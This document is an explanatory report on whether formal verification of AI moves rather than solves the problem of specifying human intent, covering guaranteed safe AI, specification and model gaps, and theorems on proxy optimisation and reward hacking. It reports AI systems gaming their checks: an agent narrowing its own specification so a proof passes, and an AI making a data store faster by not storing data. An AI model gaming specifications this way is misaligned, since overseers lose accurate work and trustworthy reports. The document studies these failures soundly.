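# Does formal verification solve the problem of specifying what humans want from AI, or only move it?

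## What a proof of safety says and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as a written rule requires. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs, and more recently on operating systems and software that runs across many machines. Some AI researchers now want to apply it to advanced AI, so that a system could act only after a proof, or a proven bound on the risk, showed that the action was safe. Critics reply that someone must still write down what "safe" means, and that this has always been the hard part.

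In this report, *intent* means what the people responsible for a system want it to do and not do, most of which is never written down. A *specification* is a precise, machine-checkable statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable.

### A sorting program and its proof

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers. This example comes from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for comparing specifications with the requests behind them. The programmer writes the specification "the output is in increasing order". In symbols, b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j, where b is the output list.

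Testing a sorting program checks its results only on the lists tried, while a proof covers every list. One such program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its correct place among those already handled. After one step the handled part holds a single number, so it is in order. If the handled part is in order after k steps, inserting the next number into its correct place keeps it in order after k + 1 steps. The whole list is therefore in order when the program finishes, whatever its length and contents. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks such an argument step by step.

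A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The specification never required the output to contain the same items as the input. The verifier could not have caught this omission because it has access only to the program and the specification, not to the original request.

Repairing the specification takes a little care. If the programmer adds "the output has the same length as the input", a program can pass by returning a row of zeros. If the programmer instead adds "the same values occur in both lists", a program can pass by dropping duplicates. The specification needs to require that each value occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Together with the ordering rule, this leaves only one correct output for any list of numbers. But the specification still doesn't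 limit how long the program takes. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds the sorted one would satisfy it, and twenty different numbers have more than two billion billion arrangements.

### What the proof leaves outside

Every result of this kind has the form *system P satisfies specification R in world model M*. This means that P behaves as R requires in every course of events that M allows. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the environment, and the proof holds relative to it. Even the sorting proof has a world model, though perhaps nobody has written it out. The proof assumes that the list fits in memory, the processor compares numbers correctly, and the compiler translates the program faithfully.

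But people want P to do what they intend in the real world. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, distinguishes three gaps that can separate what is proven from what people want.

The *specification gap* is the difference between specification and intent. (Krentsel and colleagues call it the "requirement gap", and other authors call it the "intent-specification gap".) In the sorting example, the gap comes from an omission. It can also come from ambiguity, since a company's network engineers and its billing department may interpret an instruction to prioritise VIP traffic differently. Two requirements may conflict, as when encrypting every request would exceed a strict limit on response time and nobody has stated which requirement comes first. And a specification that once matched what people wanted can stop matching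 when laws or products change.

The *model gap* is the difference between the world model and the real world. For example, a proof that a storage system survives a crash may assume that the disk saves data as soon as it receives the command, when the actual disk saves it later. Every model has to omit some details, because one that included everything would be useless for calculation. An omission is harmful when the system's acceptable behavior depends on the missing detail. Models also become less accurate as hardware and operating procedures change.

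The *evaluation gap* is the chance that a system passes its checks but still violates the written specification within the world model. Ordinary testing nearly always leaves such a gap because the tests do not reach every case. A sound proof closes it. "Sound" means that the rules of proof never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and Krentsel and colleagues add the condition that the software that checks the proof, the "trusted computing base", must also be correct. Some real systems have met this standard, including the operating-system kernel seL4. But a proof about P, R and M does not show whether the specification R matches intent or whether the world model M matches the world.

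The proof guarantees that the system is acceptable in reality if the people responsible would accept every behaviour R permits and M allows for everything that can happen in the real world. The guarantee still holds if R also forbids some harmless behaviour or M allows for events that never occur, though the system may then do less or the proof may be harder to find. The guarantee fails if R permits something those people would reject, or if something happens that M leaves out.

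In a small enough domain, both outer gaps can close. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255). The intent is that the circuit return the sum of any two inputs, with totals above 255 wrapping round to 0, so that 200 plus 100 gives 44. The specification can state this exactly, and the world model can contain all 65,536 pairs of inputs and the circuit's fixed logic. But the gaps close only for that one property. Anyone who also cares about the circuit's speed, power consumption or behaviour when hot must extend both R and M, and each extension may open a new gap.

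AI alignment researchers call the problem of the specification gap *outer alignment*, which means writing down an objective or rule that matches what people want. Getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was given is a separate problem, which they call *inner alignment*.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that an imperfect measure of a goal tends to stop tracking that goal once people or machines optimise for the measure. For example, exam results become a less reliable measure of how much pupils have learned once a school devotes its lessons to passing the exam.

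### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published by David Dalrymple and colleagues in May 2024, sets out the best-known plan for bringing formal verification to advanced AI. It groups under one name several research programmes that share three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

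Two of the co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, explain how the parts work together in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The AI can be of any kind, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. It proposes an action or a plan. The verifier then uses the world model to work out what the plan could lead to, and compares this with the specification. If the chance of a violation is below a threshold that people have set in advance, the plan goes ahead; otherwise it is blocked. The world model therefore has to support "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the AI took action B instead of action A.

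The interviewer illustrates this with a self-driving car. A neural network processes the camera images and proposes accelerating and turning the wheel. A separate Newtonian physics model represents the car and the objects around it. The specification rules out collisions and limits sudden changes of speed. The verifier uses the physics model to simulate the next few moments of the proposed manoeuvre, and if the result violates the specification, the car slows down or pulls over.

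The world model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A safety argument can rest on this prediction if the limit is correct. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation* because it covers everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. As a second line of defence, the post recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a more cautious backup when observations drift away from the model's predictions.

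### How strong the guarantee is

A guarantee can be probabilistic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the aim of this research as systems that meet their specification either with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. There are three kinds of result, listed below from strongest to weakest.

A yes-or-no proof establishes that P never violates R in any course of events that M allows. The sorting proof is of this kind.

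A sound probability bound establishes that the chance of a violation is at most some number ε. If the modellers are unsure of the probabilities themselves, M can contain a whole set of probability distributions, and the bound must then hold for the worst of them:

Pr(P violates R) ≤ ε, for every distribution in M.

The probability bound means little unless it covers a stated period. If each decision has a bound of one in a million, then ten thousand decisions together have a bound of one in a hundred, and a million decisions have no useful bound. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

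The weakest of the three is an asymptotic estimate. A procedure estimates the probability of a violation, and its answer provably approaches the true probability under M as the computation continues. But there is no bound on the error when someone stops the computation, so the user can't tell from the result whether the estimate is accurate or too low. Many methods of approximate statistical inference have this limitation.

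### How much the specification tries to cover

A proof can give a strong guarantee that a system meets its specification even when that specification is very modest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications on a scale of eight levels, from level 0, where there is no safety specification, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything that humans might want. The paper has similar scales for world models and verifiers. Ammann says that on all three scales, a higher level would justify more confidence if achieved, but is harder to achieve.

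The co-authors look for practical options between those ends and do not propose to write down human preferences as a whole. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the usual approach would be to state, for one particular setting, which conditions the system may enter and which it must avoid. A separate specification covers performance. Verification then becomes what engineers call a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a goal without passing through any forbidden condition. For an AI that helps run a power grid, the goal might be to meet demand and the forbidden conditions might be overloaded lines.

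This choice limits where the method applies, at least to begin with. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann says that the framework is not suited to producing a verifiably safe chatbot; she has in mind power grids, nuclear plants and computer code. Goldhaber would say "not yet" about chatbots, and hopes to start in tractable areas and expand from there. Public funding has also moved towards tractable areas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the British government's agency for speculative research, announced in May 2026 that it would concentrate on tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes a toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified artefacts. It says that how to widen the range of systems people can model, specify and certify is an open question.

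Even a narrow rule can be hard to specify correctly. Goldhaber gives the example of a car that should almost never cross a double yellow line. A specification that forbids crossing is easy to write and check, but a good driver would cross the line to avoid a person standing in the lane. He is also unsure which component will be the tighter constraint. He had mostly thought it would be the world model, but says the specification may also be a constraint, because it would have to express formally what it means for an AI system to harm someone.

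## The argument that proof moves the problem into the specification

Goldhaber's worry about defining harm leads to the most common objection to proofs of safety. Critics say that a proof leaves the hard problem of AI safety unsolved and only hands it to whoever writes the specification. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A proof of safety establishes that a system satisfies a specification R in a world model M.
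2. The verifier works from the system, R and M, and has no access to intent.
3. A system can satisfy R and still violate intent, if R permits something that the responsible people would reject.
4. So a proof of safety cannot show that its own specification matches intent.
5. Writing a specification that matches intent is as hard as the original problem of making the system safe.
6. So proof leaves the total difficulty unchanged.

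Step 4 is the *weak claim*. It follows from steps 1 to 3, and the sorting program that returned an empty list is an example of it. Step 6 is the *strong claim*, which follows from the weak claim only if step 5 is also true. Step 5 is about how hard a task is, and it could be true for one kind of system and false for another.

Researchers who verify programs mostly take the weak claim for granted. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes three tasks: formalization (choosing the definitions), verification (showing that the program satisfies them), and validation (assessing whether the definitions capture what someone asked for). An AI agent that writes its own specification can restrict the inputs to an easy case, so the proof succeeds even though the program doesn't do the job. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language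 Prompts* (2025) leaves validation to the user, because only the user knows what they want. It calls this "a property of the problem", which no design could avoid.

### An old argument about computer programs

The weak claim predates the field of AI safety. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on program verification that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis published in the 1970s, opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser: if someone offers a precise definition to replace a vague intuitive idea, how will they show that the two are the same?

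Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) developed this argument in detail in *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. He imagines a program that factors numbers, with the specification "given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C". The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14 and expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. The proof is still valid, even though the program would return 1 and C for any C. If the programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

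Smith also imagines a harder case than the simple task of factoring, in which a buyer wants a contract precise enough to guarantee a good refrigerator from any supplier who meets it. The buyer can specify an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power limit, a maximum cost and a volume. A cold plastic bag might meet those terms, and so might a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract is also too strict, since a good refrigerator will fail the temperature test if its owner unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside. Human contracts work because both sides interpret them using common sense that nobody writes down.

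Smith therefore held that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions agree, and he proposed calling it a proof of "relative consistency". If the program and the specification disagree, the mistake may be in either. He granted that proofs are useful, because trying to construct one forces programmers to state their assumptions and often uncovers bugs.

Smith has a separate complaint about world models. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have exposed the problem, because any proof would have relied on a model that left out the moon.

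The two complaints need different remedies. The factoring program's specification was wrong, so a perfect model of the world would not have helped. At Thule, the warning system could have been proved to meet a perfect specification, such as "raise the alarm only when missiles are coming", in a world model without the moon, and it would still have raised a false alarm.

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin replied to Smith in *Limiting Program Verification* in 1996. He accepted the weak claim and said that almost everybody in software engineering did too, including those who work on verification. He also agreed that requirements are "the logical weak point" of a computer system. But he objected to the general conclusion that Smith drew from this. Some requirements are purely mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, and people can rigorously establish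 that a specification of them is right. So whether a proof can show that a program does what people intend depends on what they intend it to do.

### The argument applied to AI

When applied to AI, the argument rests on the vagueness of "safe". People might one day write a specification of safe AI that a machine can check, or only a mathematical or philosophical definition that no computer could evaluate, or neither. Formal verification needs a machine-checkable specification, so anyone who doubts that people will ever write one for safe AI in general will expect little from verification. There is less reason to doubt that people can write a narrow specification, such as one that keeps the lines of a power grid below their rated load.

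In 2024 Andrew Dickson made a broader case against formal verification for AI safety, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers. Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems, but argued that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. This covers both of Smith's complaints, though most of the passages quoted in the reply concern the world model. Recent work on programming describes a similar shift. Amster and colleagues write that as AI models take over writing code, the hard part becomes knowing whether the code does what someone asked. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the lack of formal specifications a key bottleneck, since verification tools need a specification to check code against.

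The best-known wording of the argument comes from *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a short talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library. He said of the plan to combine a world model, a specification and a verifier that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He went on to say that advocates would still have to show him that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound, though people often repeat the quotation as a remark about specifications. His main example was a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans. His objection, that biologists don't know nearly enough about what DNA does in the body, concerns the gap between the model and the real world.

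He would prefer that people spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem. He also said he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety research. The talk therefore gives little support to the strong claim about specifications, although he did say earlier that each step, from desired properties to specification to code to reality, is a substantial difficulty.

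### Why nobody can certify that the gap is closed

The weak claim leaves open whether some other method could show that a specification matches intent. Krentsel and colleagues argue that no method can do this in general in an open and changing world. Certifying a match would require showing that R permits exactly the behaviours that the responsible people would accept, in every situation that matters. Krentsel and colleagues consider two ways to show this.

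One way is to record people's judgement of every possible case. This fails for three reasons:

- **Intent is partly tacit.** People can often judge a particular behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. In one experiment, an AI system had to speed up a program for storing and retrieving data. It made the program about six times faster by not storing the data at all. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. The specification did not say that a data store must store data, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that it had not occurred to them to say so.
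- **People discover some of what they want only in use.** A company may let an AI agent process thousands of small refunds before the agent pays out its first four-figure sum. Only then does someone realise that a person should approve large refunds. No interview beforehand would have brought out this rule, because nobody held it yet.
- **There are too many cases.** To list every situation that could affect whether the system's behaviour is acceptable, someone would need a world model with no relevant omissions. Closing the specification gap this way would therefore require closing the model gap first.

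The other way is to replace the list with a predictor of people's judgements. A predictor trained on past judgements might match all of them and still diverge from people on a new case, and there is no way to tell from the past judgements alone which of several such predictors is right. A predictor written by hand would have to capture how people use tacit knowledge, respond to unfamiliar cases and change their minds. Krentsel and colleagues call this a "human simulator" and regard it as an unsolved problem.

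Verifying the specification R itself does not remove the problem either. Someone could prove that R implies a more general specification, but people would then have to check the general one against what they intend. This may still be worth doing if the general version is short and clear. However, the chain of proofs has to end at a statement that somebody accepts on judgement.

This reasoning rests on observations about people and organisations, not on a proof, so it is weaker where those observations don't hold, as with the 8-bit adder. It also assumes that an exact match is needed, though safety requires only that R permit nothing unacceptable. Tacit and undiscovered wants make this lower standard hard to meet too, because even a cautious author could leave out a prohibition like the rule about large refunds.

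Krentsel and colleagues argue for less than the strong claim, although they conclude that formal methods "shift the gaps but do not close them". They accept that a sound proof closes the evaluation gap, that writing requirements formally can expose omissions, and that people can keep narrowing the specification gap with evidence from use. That gap might be small even though nobody can certify that it is zero.

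### Two ways to violate intent

How much a proof achieves depends on where the risk comes from. A system can violate intent while also violating R, or it can violate intent while satisfying R. These possibilities do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to the total:

Pr(intent violated) = Pr(R and intent both violated) + Pr(R met but intent violated).

The probability that R and intent are both violated cannot exceed the probability that R is violated. Hence

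Pr(intent violated) ≤ Pr(R violated) + Pr(R met but intent violated).

Suppose a company tests a system and accepts it with a 6% chance that it violates R and a further 2% chance that it satisfies R but violates intent. The risk that it violates intent is then at most 8%. If the company instead accepts a system with a sound proof that it satisfies R, and the world model is accurate, the 6% falls to zero. The proof does not change the 2%, consistent with the weak claim, but it lowers the bound from 8% to 2%.

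The true reduction may be smaller, because some violations of R are harmless. If people would have accepted a third of the behaviour in the 6%, the proof reduces the real risk from 6% (4% + 2%) to 2%. The calculation also leaves out the model gap. If there is a 3% chance of events that the world model does not cover, that 3% applies both before and after the proof, so the bound falls from 11% to 5%. Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about DNA concern this 3%, and Smith's refrigerator contract concerns the 2%.

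In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), Puxue Tan presents a framework for studying when engineers may accept AI-produced designs in safety-critical work. Tan's name for the 2% is the *specification-fidelity residual*, γ, defined as the probability that a design accepted by the automatic check satisfies the formal specification but not the actual requirement. If η is the probability that an accepted design fails the formal specification, then an accepted design fails the actual requirement with probability at most η + γ. A sound verifier makes η zero but does not change γ.

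The residual can come from ordinary mistakes. A regulation may be ambiguous, someone may copy a threshold wrongly, or an engineer may leave out a convention that colleagues take for granted, such as the load at which a strength limit applies. Reviewing and approving a specification does not show that γ is zero, and Tan warns that γ may be difficult or impossible to estimate exactly. In the paper's case study of part of an aircraft wing, an AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. These checks covered only the geometry in the specification, and an engineer had to judge separately whether the design was adequate in other respects.

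Tan also derives a condition for when the new process beats the old one. With a sound verifier,

improvement = Pr(design accepted) × (old error rate on those designs − γ).

The improvement here is the increase in the share of jobs that end with a design that meets the actual requirement. Suppose the check accepts 80% of AI designs, and the existing process would have failed on 5% of those accepted jobs. If γ, the share of accepted designs that fail the actual requirement, is 2%, the improvement is 0.8 × 3%, or 2.4 percentage points. If γ is 7%, the AI process is worse by 1.6 points, even though every accepted design has passed a sound check. The formula applies only if each design either meets the requirement or does not, similar jobs keep recurring, and rejected jobs go to a fallback that does as well as the old process. Routine engineering fits these conditions much better than a single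 decision about a powerful new AI system does.

For routine work such as refunds, people can sometimes use sampling to put an upper bound on the residual, but sampling helps very little with rare catastrophes. Tan gives the arithmetic for a different error rate, and the same arithmetic applies here. If experts judge 299 independent cases and find no violation of intent, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million cases with no violation. They would also have to recognise every violation in the sample, and future cases would have to resemble it.

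### What the strong claim needs

In the example, the strong claim would be true if the 2% rose to 8% when the company switched from testing to proof. The weak claim does not imply such a rise, so a defender of the strong claim needs another premise about the size of the residual. That premise could be that the residual grows as violations of R disappear, or that it made up nearly all of the risk from the start.

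A residual could grow in several ways. A system that searches hard for behaviour permitted by R may find some that people would reject. Tan points out that reviewers who look only at what the formal checks don't cover may miss a requirement that everyone wrongly assumed the checks covered. A company that trusts the word "proved" may also stop looking for problems it would otherwise have found.

Some evidence suggests that the residual could be large from the start. The blogger egdaylight quotes a column by the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If that pattern held for AI, the 8% in the example might consist of 0.5% that a perfect proof would remove and 7.5% that it would leave. The proof would then remove one-sixteenth of the risk instead of three-quarters.

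But accidents show the faults that remained after engineers had tested a system and put it into use. If testing had already removed most violations of the specification, the remaining accidents would naturally come from bad requirements. Developers of a neural network have much less assurance that it follows its instructions, so violations of R may account for a larger share of its risk. That share has to be estimated for each kind of system, and it can't be inferred for AI from Leveson's remark.

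The strong claim can also mean that a team might spend so long on the specification that proof saves no work overall. That could happen, but the team would still have a system that provably follows its specification, which it did not have before. *Intent Formalization* also notes that a team need not specify everything at once, and that even a few formal rules where a request is most ambiguous can be worth the effort.

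### The reply that every approach has this gap

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI do not deny the weak claim. Dalrymple and colleagues even use the specification gap to explain why advanced AI is dangerous. They write that complex tasks are difficult to formalise without leaving a substantial gap between what people specified and what they intended. The usual reply is that other approaches have the gap too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that most approaches to AI safety face similar challenges, and adds that people can at least inspect and audit what a formal specification requires. It replies similarly about world models, arguing that any strategy for safe AI depends on some beliefs about the real world that could be wrong.

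This is a good answer to someone who offers the argument as a reason to choose another method. Testers need a standard for what counts as a failure. Companies that train models on human ratings need raters who reward the right things. The threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds prefers begins with a list of people's worries, which can omit a danger just as a formal specification can. If a rival method has the same 2% residual and does not remove the 6%, that residual is no reason to prefer it.

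The reply is weaker against two other points. First, people are likely to rely more heavily on a method that promises a guarantee, so they need to know how large its residual is, whether or not other methods share it. Second, the residual may be larger for some methods than for others. A person who reviews each proposed action can notice something wrong without having a written rule against it, such as a data store that stores nothing. Suppose that, out of every 100 actions the system proposes, such a reviewer lets through 3 that violate both the written rules and intent, and 1 that violates only intent. A proof lets through no rule-breaking actions, but 5 that violate only intent. The reviewer is then safer overall, with 4 bad actions against 5, although both methods have a specification gap. A reviewer who gets tired or has to judge thousands of actions an hour might do much worse. To choose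 between review and proof, a company would have to measure both kinds of error under realistic conditions.

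## Optimisation inside a flawed specification

Even when a system meets its specification, how often it violates intent depends partly on how it chooses among the permitted behaviours. A system that searches for the highest score can choose a bad plan far more often than one that picks at random.

### Choosing the best of many plans

Suppose an AI system proposes plans for a task, and a sound verifier rejects every plan that breaks the specification R. Suppose 1% of the plans that pass violate intent, and that these score higher on the task than all the others. This is plausible because a plan that ignores an unwritten requirement does not use time or resources to meet it.

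If the system picks a passing plan at random, it violates intent 1% of the time. Now suppose it generates 100 independent passing plans and picks the one with the highest score. It will choose a bad plan whenever the 100 include at least one. The chance that all 100 are acceptable is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so

Pr(chosen plan violates intent) = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The two cases have the same specification and proof and differ only in the amount of search. More search increases the part of the risk that the proof does not cover, from about 10% with 10 candidates to above 99.9% with 1,000.

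More search can also cancel an improvement in the specification. If better drafting cuts the share of bad plans from 1% to 0.01%, the best of 100 plans violates intent only about 1% of the time, but choosing the best of 10,000 brings the rate back to 63%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that bad plans score best. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it violates intent, the highest-scoring of 100 plans is bad 1% of the time, the same as a random choice. If half of the bad plans outscore every acceptable plan and the other half score below them all, the figure is 39%. If all the bad plans score worst, search makes the system safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses "amplification" for the harmful case, in which an error that is rare in a model's ordinary output becomes common after selection. The paper adds that a simple score can sometimes rank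 the options for a task perfectly, so an incomplete measure does not always cause problems.

### Objectives that leave something out

Several theorems describe when it is harmful to optimise a *proxy*, an imperfect objective that stands in for what people want.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that omit things people value. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot receives a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving its score on that proxy indefinitely.

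The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, but because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

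Suppose the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. This uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49) and gives a total value of 16. As the system optimises the proxy, it moves resources from the second pair to the first. When all four attributes reach 5, the total value is 20, the most the budget allows. But the proxy can still rise, from 10 to about 14.1, if the system drives diversity and well-being down to zero. The total value then falls to about 14.1, which is below the starting value of 16.

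Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something in the proxy. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the total value eventually falls below any given level. The theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough for this to happen. In a related result, summarised in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang prove that an agent optimising a finite set of measurements must under-invest in any aspect of quality that the measurements omit.

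The main theorem assumes that the robot never stops and that nobody changes its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, without those assumptions, people can make each step an improvement if they can replace the proxy at regular intervals, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly compared with the rate of revision. People do this by including in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most and updating that choice as conditions change.

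### When nobody can hack a proxy

An omission does not always matter. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They compared *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions in each situation. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true objective.

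"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because the worst it can do is prefer one option when the owner values both equally.

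That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time. The two-room proxy ranks the first policy higher, at 1 to 0.9, but the owner prefers the second, at 1.9 to 1.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the system can adjust its policy's probabilities slightly in any direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected score is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. Two linear functions either rise in the same direction or allow some small change that raises one and lowers the other. Limiting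 the system to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because it can still make small adjustments in any direction within those limits.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true objective and still distinguishes between some of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes only a degenerate case. However, the proof constructs the proxy from the true objective, so it is little help to someone who cannot write that objective down.

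Hackability is also a very strict test. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policy it wrongly ranks low is one the system would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that it does not show whether the resulting policy is harmful. Laidlaw and colleagues use a narrower definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), that is closer to what a developer needs to know. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true objective is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true objective than some reference policy.

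### How much optimisation is too much

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often more optimisation does harm in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They drew a true objective at random and blended it with a second random objective to make proxies of varying accuracy. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing strength and tracked performance on the true objective. In 19.3% of the experiments, that performance rose at first and later fell.

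They explain this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, and the points form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves the point in a direction that increases the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90 degrees, the first steps almost always improve both. But when the point reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues used this analysis to design an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this decline.

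The 19.3% figure shows that the decline is common but not universal, even when nobody has designed the proxy to fail. It is not an estimate for deployed AI, because real designers try to write good proxies instead of drawing them at random, and real systems search much larger spaces.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for methods that steer a language model's output towards a proxy and let the developer adjust how strongly they do so. Under quite general conditions, as the strength increases, the true objective either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. So there may be a single best strength, beyond which further optimisation does harm. A developer who watches only the proxy score will miss that point because the score keeps rising.

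Search can also exploit errors in the world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem of Skalse and colleagues to this case. If the available policies fill a region, then any model that ranks policies differently from the real world will sometimes prefer the worse of two policies, unless it gives them all the same value. But the paper also limits how large the mistake can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than δ. Then the model will not prefer a policy by more than ε when the other is really better by more than ε, provided that the planner looks ahead no further than about

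H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] steps.

With ε = 1, the planner can look H = 11 steps ahead if the model's error δ is 1%, and 101 steps if it is 0.01%. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends H only about ninefold. A proof based on a sound overapproximation does not need such accurate probabilities, because it covers everything that could really happen, but the AI that proposes the plans may still depend on them.

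*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents the most pessimistic recent theory. It considers a fixed objective that judges only outcomes and an agent capable enough to find the best policy for it. The paper gives conditions under which nearly any such objective leads to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. "Catastrophe" here means doing much worse than a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot following such an uninformed policy would fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

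In this theory, the danger comes from competence, and random or simple behaviour is safe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. They acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. Their results concern objectives that a system maximises and do not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a safety specification is not an objective that a system maximises.

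### The reply that a specification is a constraint

In plans for guaranteed safe AI, the system only has to satisfy the specification, not make safety as high as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications with no upper limit, such as "make people as safe as possible", because a system should be able to satisfy the specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". If a rule requires the load on a power line to stay below 90% of its rating, a system that keeps the load at 80% gains nothing by reducing it further. An instruction to minimise the load would give the system a reason to keep reducing it, perhaps by cutting off customers.

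This is an advantage because it means the theorems about maximised proxies do not apply directly to the safety specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law can affect specifications, so a specification may need to be "highly accurate" to remain reliable, especially with a system that is good at optimising or planning.

The pressure returns because people want the system to do something useful as well as safe. A system with a task objective T solves this problem:

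choose the plan with the highest T, among the plans that satisfy R in M.

The rule about power lines eases the pressure to reduce the load, but it doesn't stop the search from exploiting what R omits, such as which neighbourhoods lose power first. In the best-of-100 example, R was also a pass-or-fail rule. Every candidate satisfied it, and the system still chose a bad plan 63% of the time.

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A rule that accepts every policy whose risk is below a small limit will often leave a region of acceptable policies. Within that region, the task objective is a proxy for what people want, and it is hackable unless it ranks the policies as people would or one of the two rankings treats them all as equal. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. A specification limits the set, but how much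 this helps depends on which policies remain.

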